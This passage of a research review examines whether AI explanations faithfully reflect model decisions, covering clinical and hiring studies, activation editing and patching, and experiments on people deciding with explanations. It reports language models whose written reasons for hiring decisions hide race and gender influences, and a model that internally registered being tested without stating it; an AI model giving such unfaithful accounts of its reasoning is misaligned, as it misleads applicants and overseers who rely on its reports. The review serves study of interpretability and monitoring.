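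Both problems affect the paper's most striking claim, that correct answers had less faithful explanations than wrong ones (21% of concepts changed the answer when removed, against 40%). A model is more likely to be right when several signs point to the same disease, and then removing any one of them doesn't change the answer. When its answer is uncertain, almost any change to the input, or chance alone, can produce a different one. The gap therefore need not mean, as Bolla and colleagues suspect, that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. The same applies to their finding that models with more consistent answers had lower scores.

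In the same study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. Two runs of the same model shared only 3% to 13% of their concepts, so much of the difference between models may come from how they select and word their lists rather than from different reasons for the diagnosis.

Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how sensitive the answers are and does not identify internal mechanisms. Even so, the result is useful to a doctor. If one finding on the model's list turns out to be wrong, the doctor cannot assume that the model would have answered differently without it.

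### Hiring decisions with neutral reasons

Hiring allows a cleaner test than medicine because changing the name on a résumé should not affect the decision, whereas removing a finding from a medical case changes the evidence. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés from information technology and changed only the names, to suggest that the applicant was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

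Earlier studies had found that such instructions removed bias, and Karvonen and Marks found the same in a simple setting. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the racial gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. For the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 6 to 9 points. Gaps across the main results reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

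The bias was hard to predict from the prompt. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture left the gap about the same, even though those phrases might explain the direction of the bias. An employer that tested its prompt without the company description could wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked.

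Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the commercial models' explanations in conditions where interview rates differed significantly. They searched the explanations for related words and also had GPT-4o review them. They then examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had special training in reasoning, in a setting where its interview rate was 10–11% higher for Black and for female applicants. Changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés, but none of the explanations acknowledged race or gender.

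Some of those 63 changes may not be due to race or gender, because a borderline decision can flip when any detail changes. But random flips would go in both directions equally often, so they cannot explain the overall gap.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that the task makes it easy to leave race and gender out of the explanation. Someone solving a difficult mathematical problem needs the written steps to reach the answer, whereas almost any résumé contains neutral grounds for either decision. A model can cite strong technical experience when it accepts an applicant and a lack of senior roles when it rejects the same résumé under another name, and both statements may be true. The instructions against discrimination may also have made the models less likely to mention race or gender, though the study did not test this. The researchers found the bias by comparing decisions on matched résumés, and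 nobody could have found it by reading the explanations one at a time.

### Editing the model's internal directions

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in these lists, and that moving the numbers along that direction makes the concept more or less present.

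To find a direction for race, they ran a model on texts that differed in the race they suggested and averaged the activations for each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along this direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction with length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 4 and the other averages 2, every applicant's position is set to 3, and the part of v at right angles to u does not change. They did the same for gender, at every layer and every position in the text.

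The edit reduced the gap to under 1 percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. The directions came from short invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, even when the names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of the historically Black Morehouse College. A college also signals other things, such as prestige, so the edit's success here supports the view that race caused the gap. It does not prove it, because the direction may also carry some of those other associations.

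Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.5 points or less for two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. Where there was no bias to begin with, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

Editing activations requires access to them, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, but they examined written reasons only for commercial models. Their study therefore does not show that the edit would work on the models whose explanations they found inadequate, and an employer that rents a commercial model normally could not try it. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders.

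### Activation patching

The edit belongs to a wider family of experiments on the inside of networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal calculations, often use activation patching. Suppose a model gives a refusal score of 0.9 to an application with arrears and 0.3 to an otherwise identical one without them. To find where in the network the arrears have their effect, a researcher takes these steps:

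1. Run the model on the application with arrears and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the application without arrears and note the score.
3. Run the second application again, but overwrite the activation of one part with the stored value, and let the rest of the network continue from there.
4. Compare the scores. If the score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, this part can transmit most of the effect of the arrears.
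5. Repeat for every other part of interest.

This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, where the variables are parts of the network. The computer carries it out exactly, so no hidden confounder can distort the result.

Redundancy causes the same difficulty here as in the clinical study. Suppose two parts both carry the information about arrears, and either is enough to raise the score fully. Copying one part's value from the run with arrears into the run without arrears then raises the score fully. Copying its arrears-free value into the run with arrears does not change the score, because the other part still raises it. A researcher who tries only the second experiment would wrongly conclude that the part plays no role.

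### Causal abstraction

A list of important parts is not yet an explanation that people can follow. Causal abstraction tries to provide one by matching parts of the network to the variables of a much simpler causal model. For a lender, the simple model might be:

serious mark := bankruptcy or arrears
refuse := serious mark and income below £40,000

We can test whether some part of the network represents "serious mark" by using two applicants the network approves: one with arrears and an income of £60,000, and another with a clean file and an income of £30,000. We copy that part from the first applicant's run into the second's. According to the simple model, the second applicant now has a serious mark and a low income, so the network should refuse. A refusal would be good evidence for the hypothesis because the copied part came from an approved applicant, so it can't simply have carried over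 a decision to refuse.

Researchers repeat this exchange, called an interchange intervention, on many pairs and report how often the network does what the simple model predicts. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that a variable need not be in any single neuron. A method called distributed alignment search therefore looks for a combination of directions that behaves like the variable. It learns the combination from some pairs, without changing the network, and then tests it on others.

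The search can find matches that mean little. Grant and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues arguing that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible search can match a network to any simple causal model. A high score is therefore more convincing when the search was limited to simple combinations, such as straight directions.

Patching can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. For example, if the normal activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), taking the first number from the activation at (1, 0) and the second from the one at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that patching single numbers will eventually produce activations outside the normal region for almost any shape of that region, and found similar departures from normal activations in three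 popular methods, including distributed alignment search.

Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, which can produce the output the researcher expected. The experiment would then seem to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use on real applicants. Marginal SHAP has a similar weakness, since it runs the model on combinations of features that no real person has. Grant and colleagues trained alignments with a penalty for leaving the normal range, which kept the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy in a test on a language model. They present this as a first step.

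### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object that researchers use words such as "circuit" and "mediator" without stating what has to be true for the causal claim to hold. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

- The parts under study account for all the causal pathways.
- Patching does not activate parallel pathways that are normally idle.
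- The chosen output measures the behaviour of interest.

Causal abstraction assumes that the match survives intervention and that the search found a real correspondence rather than a statistical accident. Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good test score instead of stating these assumptions. In one case they cite, Makelov and colleagues patched the direction that seemed to represent a feature, and the behaviour changed as expected. Patching another direction at right angles to it produced the same change, so the first patch had not shown that the first direction was responsible.

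Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and five treated a test score as support for a causal claim without separating the two. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the coding, so the figures do not measure how common the problem is. A second audit covered 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally include a section on assumptions. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

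The weak audit barely affects the main argument, which is about logic, but that argument needs one qualification. The result of a patch is a fact about the network, and a researcher needs assumptions only to conclude that the network normally works the same way. Karvonen and Marks measured the change in interview rates directly, so an employer can rely on that result in similar settings even if the edited direction represents more than race. Claiming that the direction is the model's concept of race would require the listed assumptions.

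### Errors in faster methods

Activation patching requires a separate run for every part of the network, which takes too much computation for large models. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Saliency maps use the same straight-line approximation, and both methods fail when the output curves.

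Suppose the output is the square of an activation a, and patching raises a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 1 = 2, which is too low by 1 because it ignores curvature.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from curvature at the patched part itself. The curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the local curvature was worse than making no correction, with errors of more than 750%.

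They propose adding the network's curvature to the estimate:

effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. A program can calculate the extra term without writing out the matrix, using about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. In the example above, the extra term equals 1, so the corrected estimate is exactly 3. Dividing the size of the extra term by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score, here 0.5. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can screen every part with little computation and correct only those with high scores. For large changes, they can divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

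The correction brings the fast method closer to activation patching, but it cannot fix problems that activation patching itself has, such as unnatural states or redundant parts.

### Training models to disclose influences

Cheah and colleagues tried to make models' written explanations more faithful. They inserted either random words or a user's opinion into questions and checked whether each insertion changed the model's answer. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not.

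The Phi-CCT scores of Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two models with about eight billion parameters each, rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. On types of question not seen in training, the best score was 0.691. A model could have earned the reward by ignoring every insertion and never mentioning any, but its correlation would then have been zero. Cheah and colleagues checked for other shortcuts, such as copying large parts of the question into the explanation, and found no sign of them.

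The researchers also tried a simpler kind of training, using correct yes/no answers to whether an insertion had changed the model's decision. The models learned to predict this about equally well when asked directly, but their explanations still did not mention the insertions.

The gains hardly carried over from one kind of influence to another. Training on random words brought Llama some improvement on user opinions, but training on user opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen did not improve in either case. This limits the method's use in lending or hiring, where the most important influences may be ones that nobody thought to include in training. A model trained to mention random words might still leave out of its explanation that an applicant's race affected the decision.

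Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, attribute such failures to training that scores each response separately. They propose scoring related responses together, and count an explanation as faithful if it agrees with what the model does on other inputs. In the hiring study, each explanation looked acceptable until the researchers compared it with the decision on the matching résumé. The same approach can train a model to give matching résumés the same decision regardless of race or gender, which would be more useful to applicants than a model that discriminates and honestly reports it. However, Pres and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which consistency training made a model agree with users even more readily.

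### Turning internal activity into text

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the experiments above used older or smaller models.

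One response is to translate the activations directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model had internally represented that it was being tested but had not written this in its output.

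A description can be false even when it allows a good reconstruction, because the reward depends only on rebuilding the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness. Because a language model writes the description, the description also needs testing like any other stated reason. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

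In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

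## Experiments on people who decide with explanations

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers test whether doctors or loan officers decide better with explanations by giving people cases with known answers, varying what the AI shows them and counting the correct decisions.

### Isolating the effect of an explanation

The basic design has three conditions: the case alone, the case with the AI's prediction, and the case with the prediction and an explanation. The difference in results between the second and third is the effect of the explanation. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe a study that left out the prediction-only condition. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge whether a patient's blood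 oxygen would fall too low, and they did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. The predictions alone could explain the improvement, so the study does not show that the explanations helped.

The AI also has to be wrong in some of the cases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define overreliance as the percentage of an AI's incorrect predictions that a person accepts. Underreliance is rejecting a correct prediction.

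Accuracy alone can hide overreliance. Suppose an AI makes the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loan applications. A loan officer who sees only the recommendations follows 60 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 70 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer follows 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, for a total of 78. Accuracy has risen by 8 points, but overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations the officer follows, has risen from 50% to 90%. The bank would make 80 correct decisions if it simply followed the AI every time. For this reason, many researchers look for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

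### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The best-known medical experiment is a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA in 2023. It involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

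Clinicians first judged two patients each without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then judged six more with predictions from an AI model, three from a sound model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see explanations, which were saliency maps laid over the X-ray as heatmaps.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73.0%, in points | 95% confidence interval |
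|---|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model, with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

All four changes were statistically significant, but they were mainly due to the predictions. With the sound model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with explanations than without them. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, so this is weak evidence that the explanations helped. With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but this was not significant (−2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes both a useful benefit of 7 points and some harm. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have remained less accurate than without AI.

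The explanations contained evidence of the bias. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut, and then make the diagnosis without its help. Most of the harm remained even though the heatmaps revealed a shortcut, which had been difficult to achieve in the laboratory tests described earlier.

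### Fraud analysts in two set-ups

Two studies of the same three professional fraud analysts show that small changes to an experiment can alter its conclusion. The analysts reviewed an online retailer's orders when its model's prediction was uncertain. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed them the order details alone, then the details with the model's risk score, and finally the details, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The list was generated by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which is an attribution method for tree-based models.

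Accuracy was 62.0% with the details alone and fell to 51.0% with the score. The researchers had chosen a sample in which half the orders were fraudulent, so 51.0% is about as good as tossing a coin. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 56.5% and 59.7%. Jesus and colleagues reported that all three methods improved accuracy over the score alone, but the improvement was not statistically significant in their own tests. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, describe it as significant. The analysts were most accurate with no AI, though they also took longest.

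Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the set-up to resemble the analysts' real work. Only 15% of orders were now fraudulent, as in the retailer's data. Analysts could pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague instead of accepting or rejecting it. Each condition used 500 orders, up from 200 or 300. The experiment also included two kinds of placebo explanation, one that listed features at random and one that listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of the order.

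The most important change was to measure the money lost through wrong decisions. If an analyst blocks a genuine $100 order, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, which the researchers valued at $300. The expected loss is $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a $300 loss, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. The third column shows the total loss as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

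| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The apparent benefit of explanations disappeared. None of the three methods significantly changed accuracy or lost revenue compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts about 15 seconds slower per order. The score now raised accuracy, after lowering it in the first study, but did not significantly reduce lost revenue. Accuracy was a poor measure of the retailer's interests. Because 15% of the orders were fraudulent, approving every order would have been 85% accurate, which is higher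 than the analysts achieved in any condition.

The analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. The placebo explanations did not have this effect, so the analysts could evidently tell sensible reasons from meaningless ones. However, they decided about equally well with either kind of explanation.

The study had only three analysts, and all of them went through the stages in the same order, so practice or boredom may have affected the later stages. An arm with 500 orders contains only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. That drop would matter to a retailer, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance. The study found no benefit from explanations under realistic conditions, but this does not prove that they have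 no effect.

### Confidence and persuasion

Experiments with newer models again show a gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

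| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer significantly increased people's accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation significantly increased their confidence but not their accuracy. People who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds again, which would make any explanation look weak. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 100 new participants in separate groups. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four groups with AI. Adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference, but each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

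Language models can also make a weak case sound strong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this affects decisions. They recruited 320 people online to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw its explanations, in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

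None of the explanation styles changed accuracy significantly, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, most clearly when the style was neutral. Extreme persuasion slowed people down and had less effect on how often they followed the AI, perhaps because they noticed the exaggeration. An unplanned analysis suggests that accuracy did not improve, even though the AI was usually right, because much of the additional agreement was with wrong predictions. People therefore became worse at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. A lender or hospital could not prevent this just by asking its model to write more neutrally.

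### When the answer becomes cheaper to check

Other experiments have found that explanations help. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this is because people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

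Five experiments with 731 participants used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error. The highlighted path did not reduce overreliance on small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance and raised accuracy on large mazes, which take a long time to solve but not to check.

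The researchers then kept the large maze but varied how hard the answers were to check. Written directions ("left, left, up") contain the same information as a highlighted path but are tedious to follow, and they worked no better than the prediction alone. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody in a small group of 15 people accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer. This is good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, which explanations can influence.

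*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) applies the idea to earlier research. It argues that explanations produce complementary performance, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone, only when they let people verify the answer. The paper lists 29 results from published studies. In 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and 21 of these showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but people had done as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. All five results where people could verify the answer showed complementary performance. One of the five is the maze task, and two others concern factual questions, where a quoted passage can show that the answer is right.

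Most explanations in lending and medicine do not let the user verify the model's prediction. "Arrears added most to this applicant's risk" describes how the model reached its score, but a loan officer cannot use it to verify that the applicant will default. The officer can verify that the arrears exist and belong to this applicant, and an explanation that names the entry makes that check easier. In interviews after the second study, the fraud analysts similarly suggested using the explanations to direct them to the relevant details and save time.

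Fok also concludes that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether explanations improve decisions. This is clearly true for the maze, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer regardless of how the AI found it. But faithfulness does matter to the officer who checks the arrears, because the officer needs to know that the model used them.

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment supports this account but also complicates it. They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test along with ChatGPT-5's answers, selected so that 60% were correct.

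| What people saw with the answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. They did better than the AI alone, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether they also did better than people alone. The result fits the theory in that readers can check a written argument about a short text line by line, but they could check the experts' explanations in the same way, and those helped much less. Fok even classes written explanations for logic questions as not allowing verification.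 Fok also classified the studies knowing how they had turned out, so the perfect match between verification and success is weaker evidence than it seems. A stricter test would be to measure the effort of checking first, for instance by timing how long people need to find a planted error, and then predict which explanations will help.

A person's skill also affects how easily they can check an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which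 would mean that the people who most need help find explanations hardest to check.

Easier checking may also explain a large positive result in medicine. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, had 4,302 online workers read extracts from radiology reports and decide whether each described something normal or abnormal. The experiment had all three conditions, and workers performed better with explanations than with the prediction alone. Explanations helped most when the AI was confident or the worker was not. The workers could compare the AI's answer with the text of the report, whereas a clinician looking at a heatmap has to interpret an X-ray. This account is a guess, because the experiment did not vary how easy the explanations were to check.

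### The balance across studies

Reviews that combine many experiments do not show a reliable benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count ignores effect sizes, but it makes a large and general benefit unlikely. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong, because they convinced clinicians to accept bad advice.

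Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis covers 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. It measures effects in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

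An update on generative AI looks more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, most of them too recent for the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and the gain was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation. Explanations may have become more useful, since a language model can set out an argument that people can follow, while older methods mostly produced lists of features or heatmaps. But the analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used stronger models or easier tasks. The researchers call this part exploratory. The analysis also measures the gain over people working alone, so it does not isolate what the explanation adds to the prediction. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison,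 people with AI still did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

### Feedback, incentives and untested explanations

The experiments may underestimate explanations because participants have little chance to learn how to use them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants never learned which of their answers were right. With explanations but no such feedback, people and the AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did an estimated 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range included zero.

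Only 24 results had both explanations and feedback, and no experiment had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. In the persuasion experiment, Marusich and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy, though 20 cases may be too few to learn from. Feedback is also harder to provide in lending than in a laboratory, because a loan can take years to default and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

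Most participants also had little at stake. Many were online workers earning a few dollars for about 20 minutes, and the effect of the 50-cent bonus suggests that people with more to lose would check more carefully. In the 2026 analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. But a doctor with a full waiting room may have less time to check than a study participant. Studies that use written cases cannot show whether the higher stakes or the lack of time matters more, and only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings.

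AI errors are also much more common in experiments than users would normally tolerate. The AI was wrong in 20% of the mazes and 40% of the logic questions, and half the AI predictions in the JAMA study came from a biased model. People who see an error only once in several hundred cases may stop looking for errors. They might then not read the explanations that help alert participants find frequent mistakes.

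Researchers seldom measured whether the explanations were faithful to the model. Genc and colleagues say they assumed their explanations were reasonable and left the question of accuracy to other work. In 12 of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers controlled the AI's advice, so there was no working model for the explanations to reflect. Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o write its reasons after making its prediction, so the reasons played no part in producing the prediction.

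When explanations fail to help, it is therefore often unclear whether people misused good explanations or sensibly ignored bad ones. An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving one group faithful explanations and another false but convincing ones for the same predictions. The second fraud study came closest by including placebo explanations, but it did not check whether the real ones were faithful either.

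## Audits and deployments in hospitals and public offices

Explanations may help a developer or auditor find a fault in a model even when they do little to help a doctor with an individual patient. Because nobody planted the fault, it isn't known in advance, and confirming it takes a second test that does not rely on the explanation.

### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised where an X-ray came from

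In 2020, many teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined whether such networks were detecting the disease itself. Many of the teams had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one source and all their other X-rays from another, so a network could get the right answers just by recognising the source.

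The auditors' findings concern reconstructions, because the teams had published instructions for building their networks but not the trained networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the auditors built hundreds of models to reflect the variations that such instructions allow.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) uses two datasets of X-rays. The first was built in the usual way, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain and had 1,596 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 96,270 others. The paper reports how often a network scored a random X-ray with COVID-19 above a random one without it, a measure on which guessing would achieve 50%.

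| Training data | New X-rays from the same sources | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and the American hospital | 99.2% | 76% |
| Valencia region | 99.5% | 70% |

On X-rays from the other dataset, the first network lost about half its advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. In case the two datasets defined the disease differently, the auditors also counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

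The auditors used explanations to find out why performance had dropped. They made saliency maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the corners of the image, the patient's shoulders, or the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. The auditors also trained a pair of networks to redraw COVID-19-negative X-rays to look positive, and the reverse. The redrawn lungs were cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but the markers and image borders often changed too.

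To test the markers directly, the auditors swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the X-ray without the disease, the swap raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random same-sized patches raised it more. In the X-ray with the disease, the swap lowered the probability only from almost 100% to about 99%, so the marker was one cue among several. Repeating the swap on a random sample of X-rays gave similar results.

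When the auditors removed the markers by cropping every image to its central part and retrained the networks, performance on the other dataset did not improve. They suspect that the networks switched to other shortcuts, such as the position of the shoulder blades. Better data helped more than cropping. A third dataset contained X-rays with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals over the same period. It had only about a twentieth as many images as the larger Spanish dataset, but networks trained on it scored 80% on the first dataset instead of 70%.

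Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut. In both datasets, a larger share of men than women had COVID-19, and the networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly. A network that used sex as a clue would therefore predict COVID-19 more accurately on both. Saliency maps are unlikely to reveal this, because signs of sex are spread across the image. DeGrave thinks it likely that the networks used sex, but did not test this directly.

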